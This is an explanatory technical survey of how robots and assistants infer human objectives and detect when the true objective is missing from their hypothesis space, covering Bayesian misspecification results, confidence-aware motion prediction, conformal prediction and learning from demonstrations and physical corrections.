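# Detecting that a person's true objective lies outside an assistant's hypothesis space

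## How an assistant infers what a person wants, and what it assumes

Many robots and computer programs help people without being told explicitly what those people want. A motorised arm on a wheelchair has to work out from joystick movements which object its user is reaching for. A household robot has to work out what a person meant by pushing it. The usual method compares a set of candidate objectives with the person's behaviour. An objective is what the person is trying to achieve, written as a goal to reach, a reward function (higher is better) or a cost function (lower is better). The set of objectives that an assistant can consider is its hypothesis space, written Θ, and θ is one member of that set.

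If the person's true objective is missing from the hypothesis space Θ, the method still produces an answer. The candidates' probabilities add up to 1, and after enough observations one candidate usually has nearly all of the probability. The same thing happens when the true objective is in Θ and the method infers it correctly. Detecting a missing objective means telling these two cases apart, preferably before the assistant has done much based on the wrong answer. Roboticists have run most of the experiments on this, though statisticians had already studied the underlying problem for decades. The same question now arises for assistants built on language models.

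### Objectives, features and the hypothesis space

The simplest hypothesis space is a short list of goals, such as the objects on a table. In richer ones a designer picks features, meaning measurable aspects of behaviour such as the distance between the robot's hand and the table, and lets an objective weigh them:

cost = θ₁ × (distance to the table) + θ₂ × (tilt of the cup)

Every pair of weights is then a separate hypothesis, so the space contains infinitely many hypotheses but can still lack the right one. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but it has one for distance to the table. Her push also changes that distance, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

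Definitions of misspecification differ in how large a gap they require. In statistics, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls a model correctly specified only if some member of it generated the data, which is almost never true in real analyses. By that standard, nearly every assistant has a misspecified hypothesis space. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) instead calls a hypothesis space misspecified when the true cost function lies far outside what the robot's parameters can express. This second definition is more useful for an assistant because small mismatches are always present and mostly harmless.

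### From behaviour to belief

To compare an objective with behaviour, the assistant needs a model of how people act when they have that objective. A model in which people always choose the best option is no use, because a single slip would rule out the truth. The common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which better options are more likely and worse ones remain possible:

P(choice | θ, β) = exp(β × value of the choice under θ) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

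The coefficient β sets how strongly an option's value affects the person's choice. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the probability that the person chooses the best option approaches 1. Designers often fix β in advance, though some methods infer it along with the other unknowns.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason for this formula. If we assume only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, then the distribution with the greatest entropy (roughly, the one that builds in the least extra information) is the Boltzmann distribution. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β. They also show that many kinds of behaviour can be modelled as choices in this way. A demonstration is a choice among all the movements the person could have shown, a comparison is a choice between two options,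 and switching a robot off is a choice not to let it carry on. In most of these cases the list of options is itself an assumption, because nobody observes what else the person considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the list can spoil the inference.

Bayes' rule then turns the behaviour model around, from "how likely is this behaviour given the objective" to "how likely is this objective given the behaviour":

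P(θ | behaviour) = P(behaviour | θ, β) × P(θ) ÷ sum of the same product over every member of Θ

Here P(θ) is the prior, the probability of θ before the person did anything, and the result is the posterior. Cognitive scientists have used the same approach to describe how people infer one another's goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* reports three experiments in which people judged the goals of animated figures moving through simple mazes, and compares their judgements with Bayesian inference over a model of rational planning.

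The denominator of Bayes' rule sums only over Θ, which assumes that Θ contains the person's true goal. This assumption is still standard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines a set of possible goal parameters, one of which is the human's, and a robot that keeps a belief over them. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, find that most work on inferring goals in human-robot collaboration assumes a discrete set of hypotheses and updates a posterior over it. Some newer systems revise the set during the interaction. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model to propose new goals, but the weights on the current goals always add up to 1.

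### Five steps toward C

A small example shows what can go wrong. A person stands in a room and at each moment can step toward A, toward B, toward C, or away from all three. The assistant's hypothesis space holds two goals, A and B. At β = 1 they give the following probabilities, with blind chance added for comparison:

| | toward A | toward B | toward C | away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
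| Goal B | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first row follows from the Boltzmann formula. Under goal A, the exponentials of the four values are in the ratio 16:2:1:1. These terms sum to 20, so the first probability is 16/20 = 0.80. Doubling β squares each term, which gives 256:4:1:1 and raises the first probability to about 0.98.

The assistant starts with 50% belief in each of two goals, A and B. The person, who wants C, takes five steps toward C. Each step has probability 0.05 under goal A and 0.02 under goal B, which multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.5. The assistant's belief in A rises from 50% to 71%, then 86%, 94%, 97.5% and 99%. A different starting point would not have helped much, since an assistant that began 90% sure of B would end about 92% sure of A.

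The assistant is 99% sure of goal A, even though goal A predicts the person's steps far worse than random choice does. The whole sequence of steps has a probability of one in 3.2 million under goal A and about one in 312 million under goal B. Under random choice, the probability is one in 1,024, which is 3,125 times higher than under goal A.

Normalising, the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1, hides this. Both likelihoods are tiny, but Bayes' rule divides each by a sum that is just as tiny. If both had been a million times larger, the posterior would still have been 99%. The likelihoods affect the posterior only through their ratio, so it doesn't show whether either goal fits well.

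An assistant that puts 60% on hypothesis A and 40% on hypothesis B is unsure which of the two is right. Those percentages don't measure whether either is right, and neither would 99% and 1%. This problem is central to the diagnosis in Bobu and colleagues' 2018 paper. They argue that even methods that carefully track uncertainty over objectives fail when the true one is missing, because all of that uncertainty is about which hypothesis to pick.

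The same thing happens on more realistic problems. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated seven-jointed arm two known goals, then showed it a path leading straight to a third, unknown one. The path was unlikely under both known goals, but less unlikely under one of them, and belief in that goal quickly went to 1. They note an exception. If the person happens to move in a way that is equally unlikely under all the known goals, the posterior stays spread out and the assistant at least remains hesitant, but this depends on luck.

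### The nearest wrong hypothesis

More observations would only have pushed the belief in A closer to 100%. This is an instance of a general result. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior of an incorrect model ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits him with noting that this set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

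The divergence measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. Write p(x) for the true probability that the person makes move x, and q(x | θ) for the probability that hypothesis θ gives to that move. Then

K(p, θ) = sum over all moves x of p(x) × log [ p(x) ÷ q(x | θ) ]

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each move's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, averaged over the moves the person actually makes. It is zero when the hypothesis matches the truth exactly and grows when the person keeps doing things that are unlikely under the hypothesis. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising the average log loss. Log loss, also called surprise, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gave to what the person did.

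For a finite list, the result follows from how the log odds between two hypotheses change. Each observation adds the log of the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. Over many independent observations, the average of these terms approaches the difference between the hypotheses' divergences from the person's actual behaviour. The log odds therefore grow steadily in favour of the nearer hypothesis, and the odds grow exponentially. In the example, a person who always steps toward C is at a divergence of log 20, about 3.0, from goal A and log 50, about 3.9, from goal B. The difference is log 2.5, so each step multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.5, the factor seen above. Random choice is nearer than either goal, with a divergence of log 4, about 1.4, but the assistant cannot infer it because it isn't on the list.

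Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show that in an infinite hypothesis space the posterior gathers around the nearest point if the prior puts enough probability close to it and the space is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, construct cases where the first condition alone is not enough. There may also be more than one nearest hypothesis. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles down within the limiting set, and the same could happen to an assistant. If A and B were equally far from the truth and the person's steps varied a little, the log odds between them would wander randomly, and the assistant could be nearly sure of A at one time and of B at another, even though what the person wanted had not changed.

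These theorems mostly assume independent observations from one fixed source. That is a poor description of a person moving around a room, and a worse one if the assistant is pushing back. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose actions affect the data they get. An assistant in this position still tends toward the closest available model, but which model is closest depends partly on the assistant's behaviour, which need not stabilise.

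An assistant could update more cautiously by raising the likelihood to a power w below 1, as statisticians do. Jewson reviews this method as a guard against overconfidence. In the example, w = ½ would bring the assistant to 99% after ten steps instead of five, but for any fixed w it would still reach the same conclusion eventually. Jewson notes that the influence of a bad prior fades as data accumulate, while the effect of a misspecified model generally does not. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) object that in large samples an ordinary posterior ends up predicting from the single best-fitting model, even when that model is wrong. They propose a different kind of posterior that permanently keeps some uncertainty.

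### Near in prediction, far in value

This matters because the assistant can't count on the nearest hypothesis being a decent substitute for the truth, though sometimes it will be. The divergence compares predictions of behaviour, but the assistant needs a hypothesis that is close to what the person values. Goal A beat goal B because it allowed slightly more for odd moves, giving a step toward C a probability of 0.05 where B gave 0.02. That difference doesn't show whether someone who wants C would be content with A.

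Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model that has the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it could easily score lower. The first model would then fit the data better, even though it has the person's values backwards. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable, but not safe, to expect that a model with the right goal will eventually do better by predicting the details of the work more accurately. In language modelling, for example, simple models of word sequences long predicted better than models built on the grammatical structure that linguists believed language has.

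In another example, the space contains the right objective but the behaviour model is wrong. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about it, and puts it off until the last day. After six days, an inference method that allows for random slips but not for procrastination assigns a very high probability to her not caring. When she finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the method now attributes the whole episode to noise. An assistant always tests an objective together with a theory of how people act on objectives, so a fault in either can make it confidently wrong.

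Published results differ somewhat on how much an error in the behaviour model affects the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, for continuous actions, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence and still lead to a hugely wrong reward. The proof uses an adversarial construction that alters the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the data set. Under a smoothness condition (strong log-concavity in the reward parameters), the paper also proves that the expected squared error in those parameters is at most a constant times the average divergence, so a better human model tightens the guarantee. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification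 of the behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Even the bound from the first paper is of limited use here, because it measures the distance between the inferred and true rewards within one parameter space and so applies only if the true reward is in that space.

This error can make a robot arm work against its user. In shared autonomy, a robot infers a person's goal and blends its own commands with theirs, commonly taking a larger share of control as its confidence rises. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, ran such a system with two known goals, a notepad and a tape measure. The user wanted to open a drawer next to the notepad. At first the arm's help did no harm, since the drawer and the notepad lay in roughly the same direction. By the time the user turned toward the drawer, the robot was confident that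 the target was the notepad, and it kept pulling that way. The two sets of commands cancelled out and the arm got stuck. With the assistance switched off, the user opened the drawer.

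## Confidence-aware prediction of where a person will move

The robot arm that got stuck between the notepad and the drawer had only two possible explanations of its user's behavior, both bad. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) adds a third by having the robot infer β as well. The robot can then recognize when none of its known goals accounts for a person's steps, and give the person more room.

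### Inferring β along with the goal

Their robot is a quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, that has to cross a room where someone is walking. It assumes that the person is heading for a known place by a fairly direct route. The value of a step is the negative of the sum of its length and the straight-line distance from there to the goal, so detours have lower values. The Boltzmann model turns these values into a probability for each possible step at any β.

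Roboticists traditionally call β the rationality coefficient, which suggests that a low value means the person is irrational. Fisac and colleagues call it model confidence instead. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but seems erratic to a robot that doesn't know about the spill.

After each observed step, the robot updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule:

new belief in β = P(step | position, β, θ) × old belief in β ÷ sum of the same product over all the β values

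About ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, were enough in their tests, and so short a list keeps the update fast. If the goal θ is also unknown, the robot can hold a belief over pairs:

new belief in (β, θ) = P(step | position, β, θ) × old belief in (β, θ) ÷ sum of the same product over all the pairs

The joint update is practical when θ is one of a few goals. When θ has too many possible values for this, Fisac and colleagues suggest keeping a single running estimate of θ and a full belief only over β. A fall in β can then prompt a new estimate of θ.

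In the running example, let β be either 0 or 1, so that there are four pairs (A or B, with β at 0 or 1), each with probability 25% at the start. The person again walks toward C:

| Steps toward C | Belief in A, β fixed at 1 | Belief in A, β inferred | Belief that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 71% | 52.6% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 86% | 50.8% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 50.01% | 99.98% |

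Each step has probability 0.25 if β = 0, against 0.05 or 0.02 if β = 1, so β = 0 quickly becomes the more probable value. At β = 0 the goal has no effect on the steps, so they are not evidence for A or B, and the belief in each returns to almost exactly a half. The extra hypothesis does little harm when the model is right. If the person had taken five steps toward A, the assistant would have put 99.4% on β = 1 and 99.7% on A.

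A person may dodge a spill and then carry on as before, so β should be able to recover. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat it as a hidden state, an unobserved quantity that can change between steps, and smooth the belief a little each time so that old evidence fades. Their longer journal version is Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*. A thesis chapter based on it, by Fridovich-Keil (2020), in *Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy*, gives the smoothing rule:

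belief before the next step = (1 − ε) × belief after the last step + ε × starting belief

ε is the probability that β has been redrawn from the starting belief. Suppose the person takes five steps toward C, then turns and walks to A. Without smoothing, the assistant would need to see eight steps toward A before β = 1 became the more likely value. If ε is 0.1 and the assistant smooths its belief over all four pairs, it needs to see only three.

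### From belief to flight path

To predict where the person will be, the robot starts from the person's current position and spreads probability over the possible next steps, then over the steps after those, and so on. It does this for each value of β and averages the results, weighted by how probable it thinks each value is. The predictions form a narrow band toward the goal when β is high and spread out in all directions when β is low. In the example, an assistant with β fixed at 1 gives a sixth step toward C a probability of 5%, while one that infers β gives it 25%.

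The planner then searches for an efficient path, rejecting any point where the estimated probability of a collision is above 1%, and replans continually as the predictions change. As the known goals explain the person's movement less well, the predicted positions spread out and the robot has to steer around more of the room. The same inference therefore detects the problem and makes the robot more cautious, without a critical value of β that triggers an alarm or a separate cautious mode.

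### Tests on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walking trajectories from 16 people, with 16 trajectories in each of three settings, and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared inferred β with β fixed at 0.05 (almost no trust in the model) and at 10 (nearly complete trust), measuring how close the quadcopter came to the person and how long its trip took.

In the first, people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew. All three versions did about equally well, so inferring β did no harm. Even the version with β at 0.05 was about as fast as the others, which Fisac and colleagues had not expected.

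In the second case, people had to walk around a coffee spill that the drone's model did not include. The drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and also arrived sooner, while both versions with a fixed β came closer to the person.

The third setting matters most here because the true objective was missing from the hypothesis space. People walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the drone's list of goals. The drone was several seconds faster when it inferred β than with either fixed value. The minimum distances were similar in all three cases, so there was no clear gain in safety. The paper concludes that the method produces safer and more efficient trajectories for both unmodelled obstacles and unmodelled goals, but for goals the results support only the claim about efficiency.

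The comparison is also limited by its baselines, which are at opposite ends of the range of β. A fixed β in the middle might have been a stronger baseline. The walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the drone. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a walking person, but as a demonstration without comparable measurements.

### What the safety certificate assumes

The method comes with what Fisac and colleagues call a probabilistic safety certificate. One of its two parts is a limit on how far the drone can stray from its planned path. A technique called FaSTrack computes this limit in advance from a model of the drone's flight and a bound on disturbances such as wind. The planner then draws a box of that size around each planned position. If the predictions of the person's movement are right, the probability of a collision at any one moment is at most the probability that the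 person is close enough to touch some part of the box.

The other part concerns the person and is much weaker. The 1% limit applies to probabilities that come from the human model, so it holds only if a mixture of more and less random walkers, all heading for known goals, describes the person reasonably well. The model also assumes that people don't react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues consider this cautious, since people who do react will usually try to avoid a collision. The drone also needs the person's position, which a motion-capture system supplied in these experiments.

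Even if the predictions are right, the planner's estimate of the collision risk for a whole path is optimistic. Computing the risk exactly would mean considering every route that the person might take, which is too slow during flight, so the planner uses the highest collision probability at any single moment. For a path with ten moments, each with a collision probability of 0.9%, the planner's estimate is 0.9%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9%, depending on how far the ten risks overlap. Fisac and colleagues rejected treating the moments as independent, which would give 8.6% here, because the figure would climb toward 100% as the planner divided time more finely. They argue that constant replanning makes up for the optimism, because the robot can abandon a path when the danger becomes visible. The 2018 paper describes the paths as collision-free "with arbitrarily high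 probability", and the abstract of the 2020 article adds the qualifier "to a good approximation".

A further problem with a fixed limit is that widening a prediction spreads the probability more thinly. The room in the experiment was 3.66 metres square, and the drone had to stay out of a square 0.3 metres wide centred on the person. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere on the floor, the probability of finding them in any given square of that size would be 0.7%. That is under the limit before the margin for tracking error is added, so a robot with no information about the person's position could treat every path as acceptable. Fridovich-Keil makes the related point that, as the robot looks further ahead, the share of the places the person could reach with a probability above any fixed limit shrinks toward zero. This spreading may be why the drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer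 to people near the spill than the adaptive one did, though Fisac and colleagues don't give a cause.

### A random walker is a poor stand-in for an unknown goal

Setting β to 0 models the person as moving at random, but a person with an unknown goal usually moves with purpose. After five straight steps toward C, most onlookers would expect a sixth, but β = 0 gives it a probability of only 25%, and gives five more in a row about 0.1%. Random steps tend to cancel out, so the prediction stays centred near the person's present position even as the person walks steadily away from it. Frequent replanning limits this error because each new prediction starts from the person's current position.

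The safest alternative is to avoid every place the person could reach. This leaves the robot little room to move, and in an example from Bajcsy's thesis *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the robot had to leave the area entirely. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) proposes something in between. The robot uses its goal model only to rule out actions whose probability is below a threshold δ, and treats all others as possible, however unlikely. In the running example, an assistant that is 99% sure of A gives a step toward C a probability of about 0.05. With δ at 0.01, it would still guard against that step, and against a long run of such steps. With δ at 0.1, it would rule the step out, and its prediction would again be too optimistic.

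How soon a robot can detect that its model does not cover a person also depends on where the person starts. In a bookstore example with one known goal, Bajcsy computed that the shortest possible detection time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds across starting positions. A person walking at one metre per second would move about one to three metres in that time.

### Cars, crowds and faster computation

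Fridovich-Keil's chapter applies the method to simulated cars as well as to pedestrians. One car swerves around a pothole, and another turns onto an access road that is not on the robot's map. The robot's predictions spread out in both cases, so the reduced confidence doesn't show whether the driver has an unknown goal or is taking an unexpected route to a known one.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the idea to a neural network that predicts traffic. In one simulated scene, a car runs a stop sign while the cars near it stay still. The network takes nearby cars into account and predicts that this car will stop too. A robot car is approaching at 21 metres per second. Its confidence in the network drops as soon as the other car moves, and it detects the danger 47.8 metres from the stop line. Without the confidence estimate, it detects the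 danger only 5.83 metres from the line, about 0.3 seconds away at that speed, and crashes despite braking as hard as it can. This safety benefit is much clearer than the one the 2018 study found for unknown goals, but it comes from a single simulated scene.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) present a direct successor in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. They keep the joint belief over β and goals but replace the full calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers run in parallel on a graphics processor. The program updates its predictions for one person about 125 times a second. Their robot moved among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with 21 possible goals, making 11 predictions a second.

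When several people were present in Lu and colleagues' trials, the widened predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. They responded by ruling out fast movement for anyone whom the camera detected as standing still. This frees up space but removes part of the protection against a person who suddenly sets off. They also saw near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between model and behaviour, and they noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot. The trials did not compare the method with a fixed β, so they show that it can run quickly among several people, but not how much the inferred confidence contributes.

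### Widening predictions from past errors

Conformal prediction widens the predicted region without estimating β. It can be added to any program that predicts movement, even one whose inner workings are unknown. An engineer runs the program on recorded cases that were not used to build it, measures the error in each prediction, and takes, say, the 90th percentile of those errors as a radius. A circle of that radius around each new prediction will contain the person about 90% of the time, provided the new cases resemble the recorded ones (strictly, that they are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information). *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses such circles to plan paths around pedestrians. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) puts spheres around the predicted positions of a worker's joints, for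 a setup and a distribution of human motion fixed in advance.

A person pursuing an objective that nobody anticipated is likely to break the condition that new cases resemble old ones. The robot can also break it, because people adjust to what the robot does, so a new plan changes the movements that the circles are supposed to cover. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes this problem and addresses it by simulating how people would respond to each plan and recomputing the circles. The result therefore depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

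Adaptive versions change the radius during operation. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) keeps a list of recent errors and a working miss rate, which it adjusts after every observation:

next working rate = current working rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the person was outside the predicted region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 5.5%, so the radius moves from the 90th to the 94.5th percentile of recent errors. A success raises the rate by only half a percentage point. Someone walking toward an unknown goal would cause several misses and make the region grow, but so would a run of camera errors. The guarantee covers the long-run share of misses in one-step-ahead predictions, so it doesn't protect a particular person during the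 first few steps in an unexpected direction.

After three misses in a row, the working rate in this example would be below zero. No past error would then be large enough to set the radius, so the radius would become infinite. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, observed this failure in simulated crowds whose behaviour shifted. The older adaptive method repeatedly reached infinite uncertainty, and a robot using it arrived in time in only 20% of runs. With their own update rule, which keeps the regions bounded in practice, the robot arrived in time in 100% of runs, but it collided in 20% of them, compared with 10% under the older method. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) instead uses elliptical regions, which can reflect how errors in different directions are related.

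Guo and colleagues also separate planning from checking. Their robot first plans a path that tries to avoid the predicted regions, then checks whether the path keeps clear of them. If it doesn't, the robot checks a few alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down, or braking while turning. If none of these passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action. Their bound on how often the robot comes too close to someone is the sum of the target miss rate, a term that shrinks over time, and the share of moments when the robot lost track of a person or had no certified action. The bound would guarantee almost nothing in a crowd so dense that the robot had no certified action most of the time.

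## Confidence when learning objectives from demonstrations and corrections

The quadcopter only had to stay out of a person's way, but a robot arm carrying someone's coffee also has to decide how to carry it. If the arm wrongly infers what the person wants, it acts on that mistake. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues applied the idea of inferring β, as in the quadcopter work, to people who push a robot arm to correct it. Their 2020 article extended it to complete demonstrations, which are the simpler case.

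### A belief over objectives and confidence

To give a demonstration, a person guides the arm by hand through the whole task while its motors only hold up its weight. The robot applies the Boltzmann model to the resulting path, or trajectory. The options are all possible trajectories, and the value of each is minus its cost, which is again a weighted sum of features with weights θ. The robot in the experiments had three features: efficiency (the sum of squared speeds along the path), the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's closeness to a laptop, which counted only within a fixed radius. Bayes' rule then gives a joint belief over θ and β, as it did for people walking toward goals.

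β is harder to interpret when the objective is a set of weights θ rather than one of a list of goals. Only the product of β and θ enters the formula, so the weights (3, 4) at β = 1 give exactly the same probabilities as (0.6, 0.8) at β = 5. A high β could mean that the objective fits the behaviour well, or only that its weights are small. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the length of θ at 1, so that the squares of the weights add up to 1, which allows (0.6, 0.8) and excludes (3, 4). The weights then represent only how the features trade off against each other, and β measures how closely the behaviour follows those trade-offs.

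The value of β depends on the units. If the robot measured its distance to the table in centimetres instead of metres, the cost for that distance would be 100 times as large. For an objective based only on that distance, the same demonstration would then give a β one hundredth as large. A value such as β = 1 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every setting. Bobu and colleagues rely on relative values and recommend using a few simulated demonstrations to decide what counts as low.

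The robot raises a flag if, for every θ, the most probable β is below a threshold ε. In the running example, where β is either 0 or 1, five steps toward C make β = 0 more than 99.9% probable under both goal A and goal B, so the robot raises the flag. After five steps toward A, β = 0 is still the better explanation under goal B, but β = 1 is far better under goal A, so the robot doesn't raise the flag. One objective that fits well prevents the flag, even if it fits only by coincidence.

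### What the sampled trajectories do to β

No program can sum over every possible trajectory, or over every θ and β. Bobu and colleagues let each of the three weights in θ be 0, 0.5 or 1 and rescaled the results to length 1, which left 19 different objectives. They combined these with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. To approximate the full set of trajectories, they drew random objectives, used an optimiser to find a good trajectory for each, and kept 1,500 of these. They say this choice of trajectories "cannot be justified theoretically" but works well in practice.

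β measures how low the demonstration's cost is compared with the costs of the sampled paths, so different samples would give different values. For a given θ, the best-fitting β makes the model's average cost equal the demonstration's cost. At β = 0, all 1,500 sampled paths are equally likely, so the model's average is their mean cost. A demonstration with a cost below this mean gets a positive β, which rises as the demonstration's cost falls. A demonstration with a cost at or above the mean gets the lowest β available.

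Near-duplicates in the sample also distort the comparison. *LESS is More* (2020) gives an example with four equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and three very similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann model gives the left side a probability of 25% just because the list contains more paths on the right, although 50% would be more natural. The paper proposes a model that accounts for the similarity between paths.

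### Twelve people and a coffee cup

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm holding a cup of coffee past a laptop, from the upper shelf of a cupboard to just above a table. The instructions differed across four scenarios, but the robot always had the same three features.

When people were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. For one of them, the belief peaked at β = 100, the top of the range. When the robot combined all 12, it became surer that the laptop was what mattered but less confident in that objective. The peak fell to about β = 1 because two people had brought the cup too close.

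In another scenario, people had to keep the arm away from their bodies, and the robot had no feature for that. After one demonstration, its belief was spread almost evenly over the 19 objectives, with most of the probability on the lowest values of β. Combining the 12 demonstrations moved even more probability to those values. With a fixed β, further observations would usually have made the robot more certain of a wrong objective.

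Bobu and colleagues then repeated this instruction with the person starting in a different position and the arm's start and end points unchanged. This time, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to stay far from the laptop. Such a path gave high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took the shortest route that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, which gave low confidence in every objective. Together, the 12 demonstrations gave lower confidence than the demonstrations that were meant to avoid the laptop, though the laptop objective still had a slight advantage.

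The last scenario produced the opposite error. People had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for this. The designers had defined it as the sum of the cup's distances from the table at all points along the path, so the ideal demonstration lowers the cup immediately and then moves it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, as one normally would. A single demonstration of this kind favoured several objectives without a clear peak, so a preference the robot had a feature for looked poorly explained. But the 12 demonstrations together identified the right objective with a reasonably high β.

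These scenarios illustrate how the method behaves, but they don't show how often it misses gaps or raises false alarms. Bobu (2020) writes in a short summary, *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, that poorly explained demonstrations always gave low confidence for every objective. The demonstrations that happened to avoid the laptop are an exception, and Bobu calls this kind of failure the method's greatest drawback.

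### When a known feature fits by coincidence

After a false alarm, the robot asks the person an unnecessary question or fails to learn from their input. A coincidental fit is more serious because the robot gets no warning and keeps coffee away from the laptop when the person wanted to keep it off their clothes. More demonstrations help only if they vary. If all 12 people had followed paths that avoided both the laptop and their bodies, the robot would have become more certain of the wrong objective with each demonstration.

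Adding features does not solve this problem, because a richer hypothesis space is more likely to contain what the person wants but also more likely to contain another objective that fits the same behaviour. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental difficulty, and expect that with richer spaces, detecting a missing objective will require more demonstrations, and more diverse ones.

Researchers have recently tried using other kinds of evidence to tell apart features that occur together. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) placed a cup next to a laptop when only the laptop mattered. They trained several models on examples in which the robot moved away from the sensitive area, and all of them learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the researchers instead kept the robot's path fixed and moved the laptop, one of the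 models learned roughly the right feature. They generated all the examples themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would choose equally informative edits.

A person's instructions can also provide the missing evidence. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) consider a demonstration consistent with both staying close to a person and avoiding a laptop. They use a language model to identify from the person's instruction which parts of the scene matter, then penalise the learned reward for depending on anything else. Their method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that use language. But it can only select from the objects and positions in the robot's description of the scene, so it would not reveal a preference about something the description leaves out.

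### Confidence from a single push

A correction gives the robot much less to work with than a demonstration. The arm is already following a planned path when the person pushes it, and the robot has to decide within moments what to learn. It first bends its planned path in the direction of the push, as an estimate of the path the person would prefer, and then compares the features of the two paths. The ordinary learning rule is

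new weights = old weights − α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. A push toward the table reduces the cup's distance from it, so the penalty on that distance goes up and the robot stays lower from then on. The trouble is that this rule learns from every push, whatever the push was for. A person who turns the cup upright will usually also move it a little up or down, and the robot will take that as a lesson about height.

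Keeping a joint belief over all θ and β would be too slow here. Bobu and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the person first decides which feature values the path should have and then chooses the push that achieves them with the least effort. Let u be the actual push, measured as forces on the joints, and u* the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows. If u is much larger than u*, much of the person's effort did not affect those features and probably served some other purpose.

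The formula for β comes from applying the Boltzmann model to all pushes that have this same effect. They lead to the same feature values, so the part of the cost that depends on θ is identical for all of them and cancels out. Only the effort remains, which the model counts as λ times the squared size of the push:

P(u | β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) ÷ integral of exp(−βλ‖v‖²) over all pushes v with the same effect

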